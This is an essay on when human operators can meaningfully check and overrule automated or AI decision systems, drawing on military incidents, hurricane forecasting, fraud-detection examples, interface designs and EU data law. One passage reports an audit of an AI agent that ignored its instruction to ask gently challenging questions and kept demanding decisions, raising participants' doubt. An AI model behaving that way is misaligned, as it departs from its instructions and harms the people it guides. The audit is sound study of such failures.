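| Information independent of the system | She can only check the system against itself |
| Time | She approves the result before she has looked at it |
| Competence | She has the evidence but cannot tell what it means |
| Power to act | She objects and nothing changes |
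| Protection if she overrules the system and is wrong | She follows the system even when she has good reason to doubt it |

### Petrov's five minutes

Stanislav Petrov, who judged a Soviet missile warning false in 1983, had only some of these. An alarm was sounding, and the warning had changed from "Launch" to "Missile strike". According to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, he had 25 minutes before a missile might land and decided after five.

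No second instrument could settle the question for him in that time. His independent information was his general knowledge that a country would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles. In *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, Hew mentions a strategy from the psychologist Gary Klein that fits this case well. Experienced decision-makers try to think of a plausible story that explains why an enemy would be there, and if they cannot, they reject the idea that it is an enemy.

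Petrov had little formal authority. Protocol required him to report an attack, and others would decide whether to retaliate. But his superiors depended on his report, so in practice he could stop the warning before it took effect. Like Niu's messengers, who controlled what reached the emperor, he controlled what reached his superiors, and he used that control to hold back a false warning. The protocol did not protect him, and if the missiles had been real, he would have had to explain why he had disobeyed it.

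His decision may have prevented a nuclear war, although nobody can know what Soviet commanders would have done with the warning. It also helped that one possible mistake was far worse than the other. If he wrongly dismissed a real attack, his superiors would have lost some minutes before radar probably revealed it. Passing on a false warning might have led them to launch missiles that nobody could call back. He later described his guess as 50-50, and even at those odds, doubting the warning was probably the better choice.

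### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship had some of the US Navy's most advanced sensors and a highly trained crew. According to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, its onboard systems did not malfunction.

The airliner took off at 10:17 from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew checked the airliner's identity with a device that sends aircraft a coded signal and reads their replies, and got the type of reply that civilian planes generally give. At 10:20 the device picked up a type of reply that Iranian military aircraft regularly gave. The display showed this reply next to the airliner's symbol, so the crew thought it came from the airliner. The device was probably still directed at the area around the airport, where a military plane had answered. Buijsman and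 Veluwenkamp present this explanation as fact and say that an operator had forgotten to reset the range, while Hew calls it plausible speculation that nobody has officially confirmed.

A second confusion arose over the airliner's track number. The Vincennes had first tracked the plane as 4474, while a frigate sailing with it tracked the same plane as 4131. The merged track kept the frigate's number. At 10:22 the captain asked, "What is 4474 doing?" By then 4474 was the number of a different aircraft, which was descending and accelerating over the Gulf of Oman. Hew says at least one crew member seems to have typed in the number and retrieved that aircraft's data. The crew apparently came to think the approaching plane was descending, as an attacker would, when it was climbing.

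The ship also had information that could have corrected the crew. The flight was in the commercial schedule, but the man checking it got confused by the region's four time zones, and the ship's sharp turns sent the papers flying. Other screens showed the plane climbing, but they were far from the one the crew used to track it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp blame the crew mainly because contrary information was "readily available". "Readily" seems too strong, since the screens were far away and the schedule was hard to consult.

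The captain had the power to hold fire, and his crew had the training to understand what the other screens showed, but they lacked independent information in a form they could use within minutes. Petrov's decision took about as long as the time between takeoff and the captain's question, but waiting was much easier for him. The captain believed a hostile plane was within 20 nautical miles and coming closer, so each further check seemed to put his ship at risk.

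In this case, 290 people died because of a human decision. The first identification had been correct, and most of the later errors came from how people used the equipment. The decision to fire neither followed a machine's recommendation nor overruled one. The case is therefore a warning against treating a human decision as a safeguard in itself.

Hew goes further, arguing that a commander is a moral agent only if he handles information by its meaning, not merely as symbols, and can check that his sensors are working and that his crew is using them properly. The typed "4474" is a good example of failing the first condition, because the captain meant the approaching plane, whatever its number. But the second condition is too strict. Petrov could not check the satellite, and few people would deny that he acted as a moral agent. The ability to check sensors is better understood as making a commander's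 authority effective than as making him a moral agent.

### Forecasters with a model that beats them

Hurricane forecasters in the United States are better placed than Petrov or the captain. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using AI models in June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the model blends its forecasters consult, as its operations chief, Dan Brown, told the news agency AFP in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). People still decide the official forecast.

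DeepMind's model now predicts where storms will go better than official forecasters do. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that, up to 6 September 2026, the model's track errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts. It was the second year in a row that the model had done better at most lead times. The model and the official forecasts were about equally accurate on storm strength.

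The forecasters meet most of the five requirements:

- *Information.* They have live data from aircraft and satellites, which Brown says an algorithm does not look at to determine a storm's current structure. They also have physics-based models, which tend to make different kinds of errors from AI models.
- *Time.* They issue a new forecast every six hours, which is a long time compared with five minutes in a warship.
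- *Competence.* They see within days how each forecast turned out.
- *Power.* The official forecast is theirs to write.
- *Protection.* The NHC accepts that it will lose some accuracy by changing its forecasts gradually, so a forecaster who does not follow every jump in the best model is following accepted practice.

Forecasters do not know why the model gives the answers it does. Lowry calls it a "black box" in Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, and another researcher says this makes forecasters a little uncomfortable. They can still judge the model by comparing its past forecasts with what the storms did. In 2025, for example, the European weather centre's AI model predicted storms' paths well but their strength so poorly that long-term averages would have been more accurate. A forecaster needs to know about that weakness, but not what inside the model causes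 it.

The main benefit of giving forecasters the final say is a steadier forecast. A model's predicted track can swing from one run to the next, and a county cannot keep changing its evacuation plans. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its predictions shifted much more than the official forecast. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. In October the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. But according to Meszaros, the NHC's blended forecast was better on the storm's strength.

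It is hard to say whether this steadiness is worth the lost accuracy. A forecast that changes slowly is easier to act on, but it also stays wrong for longer if the first position was wrong. None of these figures measures whether people make better evacuation decisions after a steadier forecast. Programmers could also smooth a model's output automatically, so steadiness favors the forecasters only as long as they smooth forecasts better than a program would.

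The NHC is less frank than Lowry about how its official forecast compares with the models. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, but the comparisons Lowry reports contradict this for storm tracks in 2025 and 2026. Hogsett is more convincing when he explains that the NHC tested the new models before relying on them and studied where each one was weak, since this is how forecasters learn when to depart from a model.

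### Fighter planes, job interviews and a school

In the 2003 Iraq War, US Army crews operating Patriot missiles fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators followed the system's automated threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. The errors gave them reason to distrust the system, but general suspicion was not enough to give them effective authority. A faulty display does not show whether the next aircraft is hostile, and an operator who fears an incoming attack needs another way to find out.

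The hiring managers who use HireVue have the recordings, the skill to judge an interview and the power to ignore a score. They mainly lack time. Suppose one of them has 200 interviews of 20 minutes each. Watching them all would take about 67 hours, so an employer who allows her two days has in effect decided that she will rely on the scores. Giving her the final say costs the employer almost nothing, but it barely helps most of the rejected candidates because she doesn't have time to watch their interviews.

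Missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, and the facts about the strike are still in dispute. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), US officials have said that the military used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program that runs on Palantir's software, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

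Press reports largely agree that US forces hit the school by mistake and that outdated intelligence contributed, but they disagree about AI's role. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that an intelligence error on the target list was probably to blame. Semafor's sources blamed people in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review who named flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarises that report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a title that mentions only one of the four causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Investigators submitted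 findings to US Central Command in April, Egypt Independent reports, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would show only that someone had formal authority. Semafor reports that public information and satellite images showed a school with its own walls and entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. If the person who approved the strike saw only the outdated information, her approval was not a check on whether the target was correct.

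She may not have had much time either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, though it doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, since many people worked at once and may have prepared some strikes earlier. Still, former officials told O'Connor that the people behind such systems may be unable to keep up.

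### Tracking and tracing

If a person can make the final decision and still control so little, control must involve more than having the last word. In 2018, van den Hoven, who had coined "epistemic enslavement" 20 years earlier, and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed an account of "meaningful human control". *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) sets out the account's two conditions.

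*Tracking* requires the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that what it does changes when those reasons change. *Tracing* requires at least one person in the arrangement to understand what the technology can do and to be aware of her moral responsibility for its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the idea from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who had used it to explain when a person controls her own actions.

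The Vincennes failed the tracking condition. The plane was an airliner, which gave the crew a decisive reason not to shoot, but this made no difference to what the ship did. One mistake need not mean that tracking is absent, but here the tracking was not robust, because a reused number and a reply beside the wrong symbol were enough to keep the crew from knowing that their target was an airliner.

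It met the tracing condition only in part. The captain presumably knew that he would answer for firing. But he asked about a number without realising that it now belonged to another plane, so in that respect he did not understand the system. One could also trace the error to whoever designed a display on which numbers could be reassigned unnoticed. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, asks whether a designer should answer for a user's action that the technology encouraged but did not force. He argues that facts about who caused what and who knew what cannot settle this, and that tracing also needs a norm about who ought to be responsible.

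A system can also be under meaningful human control without a person having final authority over each action. The red lights at LaGuardia's runway entrances switch on without a controller's decision, but they respond to an approaching plane, which is the reason a truck should stop. In that respect they track human reasons better than the Vincennes did, even though its captain was in command.

The weak point of the tracking condition is the word "relevant". Kuilman doubts that designers can identify in advance every reason that will matter to everyone a system affects. He therefore wants people to be able to contest a system throughout its life, so that reasons its designers overlooked can still change it.

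### Patients as a source of information

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that a medical system can track people's reasons only if somebody listens to those people. Their example is NarxCare. Its maker has not fully disclosed how it calculates patients' risk scores, but a long journey to a pharmacy or a history of sexual assault can raise them. People in the countryside often live far from any pharmacy. In one study they cite, 20% of the patients the system flagged for apparently shopping around for doctors and pharmacies had cancer.

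They also describe a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue around the womb. A hospital discharged her because of a high score, without giving her a chance to explain. It later turned out that her record included her pet's medication. She could have helped clear up the mistake in a minute, but the score had already made her look unreliable.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio call this an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower. They argue that control requires tracking the relevant reasons, that the people and machines involved can track only the reasons that reach them, and that epistemic injustice keeps some reasons from reaching them. Clinicians can suffer it too, when fear for their licences keeps them from saying why a score is wrong.

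The argument works best where the patient knows something that nobody else can supply. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept that this is less often true in radiology, where a scan may contain most of the relevant information. A doctor can also listen to a patient without believing everything she says, and some people who ask for opioids do conceal an addiction. The doctor needs to weigh what the patient says as evidence, which isn't possible if the score determines in advance how much the patient's word counts. The patient is often the doctor's best source of information independent of the system, so ignoring patients also weakens the doctor's own authority.

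### Being able to contest a decision

In *Design for Operator Contestability*, Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025) start from the operator instead of the whole arrangement. They argue that people who oversee a system must have enough control to be fairly held responsible for its decisions, and that designers have a duty to give them that control. An operator can contest a decision only if she has access to the relevant reasons and the authority and mental capacity to act on them.

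This covers most of what went wrong in the six cases. The person who approved the Minab target may not have had access to the information that the building was a school. The recruiter has access to the interviews, but no one has the capacity to watch 67 hours of them in two days. Capacity also depends on skill, so an operator can lose it through long reliance on a system.

Authority is the least clear of these requirements. Niu retells an old Chinese story that shows why permission to disagree is not enough. The chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept silent, and some said it was a deer. He later had the last group prosecuted, and everyone at court then feared him. None of the officials had lacked information, time or competence, and nobody had forbidden them to speak. This also hurt the emperor, who could no longer rely on his officials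 to correct the chancellor.

An operator therefore needs protection for reasonable decisions that turn out badly, including decisions to overrule a system that was right. In the 1,000-question example, even the person who used her warning sign well was wrong in 20 of her 70 overrulings. If a hospital punished her for each of those 20, she would soon stop overruling the system, and the 50 correct overrulings would be lost too. Many workplaces probably do something like this unintentionally, because an employee can blame the system for a mistake only if she followed it.

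Full immunity would go too far, because people make fewer errors when they are accountable for their overall accuracy. It would be fairer to judge operators by what they could know at the time, and to ask them the same questions whether they followed the system or overruled it.

### What if the system is simply better?

Meeting all these requirements takes money and time, and one might doubt that it is worth it. If a system decides better than the operator, giving her the last word seems likely to make the results worse. The hurricane forecasts offer some support for this, since publishing the model's forecast unchanged would have been better if only the average track error at five days mattered. So do the diagnosis experiments in which doctors who overruled a more accurate program were usually wrong.

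Part of the reply is that an operator with effective authority need not use it often. As in the 1,000-question example, she can improve on a system that is better than she is by overruling it selectively, and information, time and competence allow her to recognise the right cases. The objection is strongest against someone who can overrule the system but lacks the means to do it well. That person should usually defer, and her employer should either give her the means or stop describing her as a safeguard.

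Average accuracy also doesn't measure how bad the errors are. Suppose a person's overrulings cause 20 small losses a year, of 1 unit each, but once in 20 years prevent a disaster that would have caused a loss of 1,000 units. She adds 20 units of loss a year and prevents an average of 50. A one-year study would very probably find that she only did harm. This is a reason to keep people like Petrov in place, but it is easy to abuse, since anyone can defend a bad record by imagining a large enough disaster, so the operator must have a realistic chance of recognising the disaster when it comes.

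The objection also assumes that someone has shown the system to be better at the task. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven may have improved since then, but its speed in producing targets is not evidence that it selects them well.

Even when a system has proved reliable, people can keep the last word over its use without deciding every case. The NHC tests each model, decides what to use it for and can reduce its weight when it performs badly. Forecasters can therefore benefit from DeepMind's track forecasts without also accepting the European model's poor estimates of storm strength. The track record so far suggests that they should now depart from DeepMind's model less often when forecasting tracks four and five days ahead.

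The objection will sometimes be right. If operators have had good information, enough time and prompt feedback, and still do more harm than good when they overrule the algorithm, an organisation has a strong case for limiting their power to do so, at least where the question is factual and the errors are not catastrophic.

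## Which designs help an operator to check and overrule a system?

The people who design a system cannot protect an operator from her manager or add hours to her shift. But they choose what she sees, in what order, and what she must do before she can click "approve". Researchers have proposed at least six designs that might help her notice and overrule a wrong output:

| Design | What the operator sees | What she does | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
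|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | What the output is based on | Judges whether the reasons are good | Too much trust | Often no help, sometimes harmful |
| Uncertainty estimate | How likely the output is to be right | Checks the doubtful cases | Equal trust in every output | Helped in two recent trials |
| Judging first | The case, then the output | Records her own answer before comparing | Skipping the evidence | Mixed |
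| Defeater | Information against the output | Weighs it against the output | Contrary evidence that is hard to find | Parts tested, whole design not |
| Reflection machine | Questions about her decision | Answers them before confirming | Approving without thinking | Hardly tested |
| Adversarial collaboration | The case against her own decision | Answers it, then decides | An output she can simply copy | Not tested |

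A fair test of a design has to count the right outputs that operators reject as well as the wrong ones, because an operator who rejected every output would catch every error. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice, calls rejecting a wrong output a "corrective override" and rejecting a right one a "detrimental override". A useful design adds more corrective overrides than detrimental ones.

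### Explanations and estimates of uncertainty

An explanation might list the features that raised a family's fraud score, so that the official can reject the score if the reasons are bad. But a wrong output can come with a convincing reason, and an official who wants to save effort may not read the explanation.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online crowd workers made decisions about tutoring with an AI's help. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion as a label alone, the tutors got the answer wrong 66% of the time and the crowd workers 75.5%. The researchers also tried adding written reasoning and highlighted passages. People who saw wrong suggestions in any of these forms made more mistakes than a control group who saw none.

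*Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews research suggesting that explanations can also make people more willing to accept an output whether or not it is correct. In one of the studies, Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. But in the skin disease study, citations that only seemed relevant misled some physicians.

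Explanations seem to help operators when they save enough work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. By that standard, a copy of the one document that triggered a fraud flag is a better explanation than a list of 40 weighted features.

An uncertainty estimate helps an operator decide which cases to check. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six kinds of support in an experiment with 108 people, who each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. Those who saw confidence levels became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004). Only 18 people tried each kind of support, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller benefits from the others. Confidence levels fail when the system is confidently wrong,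 because they draw the operator's attention away from the case that needs checking.

A stricter version hides an output when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 clinicians cases of acute breathing failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or several of these at once. The clinicians' treatment decisions were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw wrong predictions. When the researchers replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you", accuracy partly recovered, but the clinicians left more conditions untreated than they had without AI.

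The participants had all ticked a box confirming that a hidden prediction could be either positive or negative. Some may still have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, as a controller might when no alarm sounds. The test also favoured the design, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A hospital would have to estimate which predictions were wrong.

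### Judging before seeing the output

A system can also withhold its output until the operator has recorded her own judgement. She then has to examine the evidence before she sees the system's answer, and she has a record of where the two disagreed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such "forcing" steps to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a routine. It adds that people often find the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome.

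*AI Watchdog* reports that forcing steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and none of the three forcing designs reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs failed especially with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who probably need them most.

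The participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment answered every question before they saw the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they changed 94 of their 203 right answers to wrong ones (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%). They were therefore slightly more likely to give up a right answer for bad advice than a wrong answer for good advice. They might have done even worse if they had seen the suggestions first, which the experiment did not test. But committing to an answer first did not enable them to tell good advice from bad. An operator who judges first learns when she disagrees with the system, but she still needs some sign of which of them is right.

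Judging first can also remove the reason for having the system. The hiring manager with 200 recorded interviews would have to watch all 67 hours before seeing any scores. If her employer required her to judge first on only a random tenth of the interviews, it would take her less than seven hours, keep her in practice and show how often she and the software disagree.

### Showing the case against an output

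Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose that designers build defeaters into the screen, using a method from engineering. Engineers list the ways in which a machine could fail and plan for each one. Designers of a decision system would list the ways in which an output could be wrong and look for information that would reveal each mistake. For a program that flags benefit claims as possible fraud, the list might look like this:

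| Source of error | What the official might see |
|---|---|
| General inaccuracy | The flag rests mainly on a feature that has little to do with fraud |
| A changed world | Fraudsters used to follow this pattern but have since changed their methods |
| Missing information | The family has sent a letter from the childcare provider |
| Bias | The flag would disappear if the family had another nationality |
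| A meaningless correlation | Probably nothing, since designers have to rule this out before they build the program |

In the Dutch childcare benefits case, many people who worked with the fraud system knew that a group of criminals had moved on to other regions and methods, but nobody updated the model.

To see what a defeater could change, suppose a program checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. It flags 40 of the fraudulent claims and 95 of the 950 honest ones. An official who sees only the flags investigates the families behind all 135 flagged claims.

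Now suppose the screen also shows whether a family has been registered at its stated address and paid taxes for several years. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest this check because the criminals had used fake addresses. The flagged families might divide as follows:

| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Registered for years** | 4 | 57 |
| **Not registered for years** | 36 | 38 |

Before the check, the chance that a flagged family was cheating was 30%. It is now 7% for the families in the first row and 49% for the others. If the official stops investigating the first group, she spares 57 honest families and misses 4 fraudulent ones. (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that it may be better to send such claims to another reviewer than to accept them directly.)

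The address is a *rebutting* defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is honest. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the flag as evidence. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take a measure of such strength from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, which here becomes:

*strength of the flag = log [probability of a flag if the claim is fraudulent ÷ probability of a flag if it is honest]*

In the example, the program flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones, so a flag is eight times as likely for a fraudulent claim. Suppose that it flags 40% of honest claims from families without Dutch nationality. For these families, a flag is only twice as likely for a fraudulent claim as for an honest one. If they commit fraud no more often than others, the chance that a flagged family in this group is cheating falls to about 10%. An official who learned this would have good reason to distrust the flag,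 even without learning anything new about the particular family.

Defeaters can also mislead. If the program had already used the family's address history, the official would be counting the same evidence twice. Too many warnings may lead her to ignore them all, as the Therac-25 operator did with her error messages. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp leave open how strong a defeater should be before the screen shows it.

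The design as a whole is still a proposal, but some of its parts have been tested. For example, people decided better when they were warned that a case was unlike the training data.

*CHORAL* (2026) describes a related design in which a group of AI agents interprets patients' own health data and offers clinicians alternative interpretations. Clinicians rated it 0.61 points higher than a single agent for helping them find grounds to challenge its judgement, and 0.50 points higher for helping them see what to verify. These ratings do not show whether clinicians caught more errors.

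### Asking questions instead of giving answers

A reflection machine is a second program that questions the operator about her decision. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes how one could work. The machine receives the facts of the case and the first system's recommendation. After the operator makes a provisional choice, it asks about the weakest evidence for that choice, the strongest evidence for the alternative, or a missing test that could change the answer. She then confirms or changes her decision.

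Haselager and colleagues give the example of a 40-year-old man with chronic back pain. A prediction tool estimated his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment. His pain persisted until a physiotherapist there thought of spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirmed it, and three months after surgery he had no symptoms. They argue that a reflection machine could have directed the surgeon to this diagnosis. That is plausible, but they chose a case in which stenosis turned out to be the right diagnosis. A machine that prompted surgeons to consider it for every patient with back pain would also lead to many unnecessary scans.

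A reflection machine could help some of the 38 honest families whom the address check left under suspicion. Suppose one of them moved last month. When the official marks the claim for investigation, the machine prompts her to say what she would expect to find if the family were honest. She thinks to call the childcare provider, learns that the children attend every week, and drops the case. The defeater changed the outcome by displaying a line about the address, but the reflection machine helps only if she has time to call and permission to act on what she hears. If 400 other claims are waiting, answering the question becomes a formality. The advantage of this design is that the people who built the system did not have to anticipate families who had just moved.

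There is little evidence on how well it works to have a machine ask its operator questions. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) classifies the questions a machine could ask and leaves testing their effect to later work. It cites an experiment in which people judged the logic of an explanation better when it was phrased as a question. In Chen and colleagues' test, AI-generated questions about the system's suggestions did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.30).

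Jovchevski and colleagues recommend both defeaters and reflection machines, but have tested neither. They accept that reflection machines do not suit decisions made in seconds, and that operators may start to answer mechanically. To prevent mechanical answers, they propose unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the operator has written. They worry less that the machine will mislead operators, because it asks questions rather than stating facts.

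This seems too optimistic, because questions can also put pressure on people. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audits an AI agent that guided people through a reflection programme in a randomised trial. The agent was instructed to ask gently challenging questions, but it almost never did. It was also instructed to ask for a decision at each step, and it kept doing so. The more decisions it demanded, the more doubt participants reported afterwards. People who answered the same questions in a journal were not harmed in this way. A reflection machine built on a language model could go wrong as this agent did, although the programme was not about checking an algorithm's output.

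### A system that takes the other side

In the "adversarial collaboration" that Malone and colleagues propose, the person decides first, and the AI then looks for evidence against her decision, other explanations of her evidence, or the best argument for the opposite view. After one or more rounds of this, she makes the final decision. The AI never recommends a decision, so she cannot simply copy one. Malone and colleagues adapted the idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who used the term for experiments that disagreeing scientists design together.

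Malone and colleagues have not tested the design, and it may not reduce errors. The person in the 1,000-question example is right 80% of the time, so an AI that always objects will object to 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones. If she gives way to 5% of the objections when she is right, she adds 40 errors. To make fewer errors overall, she has to give way to more than 20% of the objections when she is wrong. People may not be that discriminating, since participants without feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did not learn to distrust a model that was always wrong.

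An AI that objected only when it had strong evidence would avoid this problem. But each objection would then amount to a recommendation that the operator change her mind, and she might start deferring to the objections.

When the question is whether a tumour is cancerous, Malone and colleagues think accuracy matters most and a system that simply gives its own answer may be better than adversarial collaboration. They see more use for adversarial collaboration when little is at stake, as with a radio DJ's playlist, or when the person knows things that the AI does not, such as what a patient values. With Dr. Parker's patient who had the small blood clot, for example, an AI could have given Dr. Parker the best case for blood thinners and left her to weigh it against the patient's fears.

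### Dividing the task

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that checking a reliable system is a bad job to give a person. They built on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She pointed out that employers automate decisions because human judgement is not good enough, and then ask a person to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. She also noted that even highly motivated people can watch a display attentively for only about half an hour if little happens on it.

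Zerilli and colleagues add that the danger depends on how reliable the system is. People watch a poor system closely because they expect it to fail, and if a system is almost perfect, it hardly matters whether they watch. The dangerous systems are those in between, which work well enough that people relax but still make errors that people need to catch. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that training or warnings can help much, but they are more hopeful about "catch trials", in which an employer plants errors to keep people alert.

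Their main proposal is to divide a task into parts. If a system is nearly perfect at a part, it takes over that part completely and nobody has to watch it. The person does the rest, which should be enough to keep her absorbed. Their example is a program that New Zealand's accident compensation agency planned to introduce in 2018. The agency receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. The program can approve a simple claim, such as one for stitches after a cut, but it cannot decline any. Staff handle every claim it does not approve. Its mistaken approvals may cost the agency money.

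This arrangement is sensible, but the proposal is unclear about how good a system has to be. Zerilli and colleagues use "near perfect" and "better than human" as if they meant the same thing. The system in the 1,000-question example is better than the person and still makes 100 mistakes.

Later findings support parts of their account. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study became less careful when they had a better AI, and the Swedish screening trial succeeded with an AI that decided how many radiologists read each mammogram. But few experiments have compared dividing a task between a person and an AI with having the person check all of it.

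Under any such division, handing over a case can influence the person who receives it. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians made different mistakes when they knew that a system had passed a decision to them. Staff in New Zealand who see only the claims that the program did not approve might come to distrust them. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp report something similar in the Netherlands, where officials who opened the file of a flagged family often read it very critically. An agency could counteract this by mixing in some claims that the program would have approved, without marking them.

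### When is no check better than a poor one?

A weak check can do harm by making a system look safer than it is. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that human involvement made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate.

Jovchevski and colleagues add a moral objection to checks that exist only in name. They think a system's mistake in a life-and-death decision is more troubling if a person deferred to the system than if the system openly had full authority, because the person was there to exercise judgement on behalf of those affected. The victims might not care about the difference, but it is a good reason not to appoint someone whose only function is to sign. Jovchevski and colleagues want to keep the operator and give her better support.

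A poor check also uses up time. Suppose the official has four and a half hours for the 135 flagged claims, or two minutes for each. She can do little except confirm them, and the agency would learn nothing from her signatures. In the same time she could investigate nine claims for half an hour each. If she chose the nine at random, about six would probably turn out to be honest, and the agency would learn that most of its flags are wrong.

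Letting this program open investigations by itself would still be a mistake, because 70% of those investigations would be of honest families. When both the check and the system are poor, the agency should stop using the system for that decision or use it much less.

Removing the check makes more sense where the operator's overrulings do more harm than good and mistakes are small or easy to reverse. Even then, someone should audit a sample of the decisions and hear complaints. Approving a claim for stitches could meet both conditions, but accusing a family of fraud does not, because the family can lose years of benefits before anyone corrects the mistake. For such decisions, the agency could flag only as many cases as its officials have time to investigate properly, which would be nine in this example.

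## What does the law require of a person who decides with an algorithm?

An agency that uses a program to accuse families of fraud may not be free to choose how much it checks the program's results. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that computers make about people on their own. The EU's AI Act of 2024 will soon set standards for the people who oversee certain AI systems.

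### Can a signature take a decision outside Article 22?

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a typical example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

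In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed a loophole that the word "solely" seems to create, which is that a computer has not decided alone if an employee signs each refusal. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first opportunity to interpret the article.

The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal what went into it or how much each factor counted. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

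The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the score played a "determining role" in whether the bank lent. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates it. A loan officer in that position resembles van den Hoven's dependent user, who can account for what she did only by pointing to the system. The ruling did not make all scoring illegal, because the German court still had to assess whether German law contained a valid exception, according to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

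The ruling was about a score that one company passes to another, and it did not settle what happens when an official signs the output of her own agency's program. But the reasoning seems to apply to that case too. If a score that practically determines the outcome is already the decision, signing it afterward does not make it a human decision. HireVue's interview scores are even closer to the SCHUFA case if an employer nearly always rejects applicants with low scores, although its managers are free to watch any interview.

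But how often someone follows a system is poor evidence of whether she is deciding. Suppose a program is right in 990 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches all ten errors follows it 99% of the time, and a colleague who approves everything follows it 100%. To tell them apart, a court would have to look at what else they saw, how long they spent and what happened in the ten cases the program got wrong.

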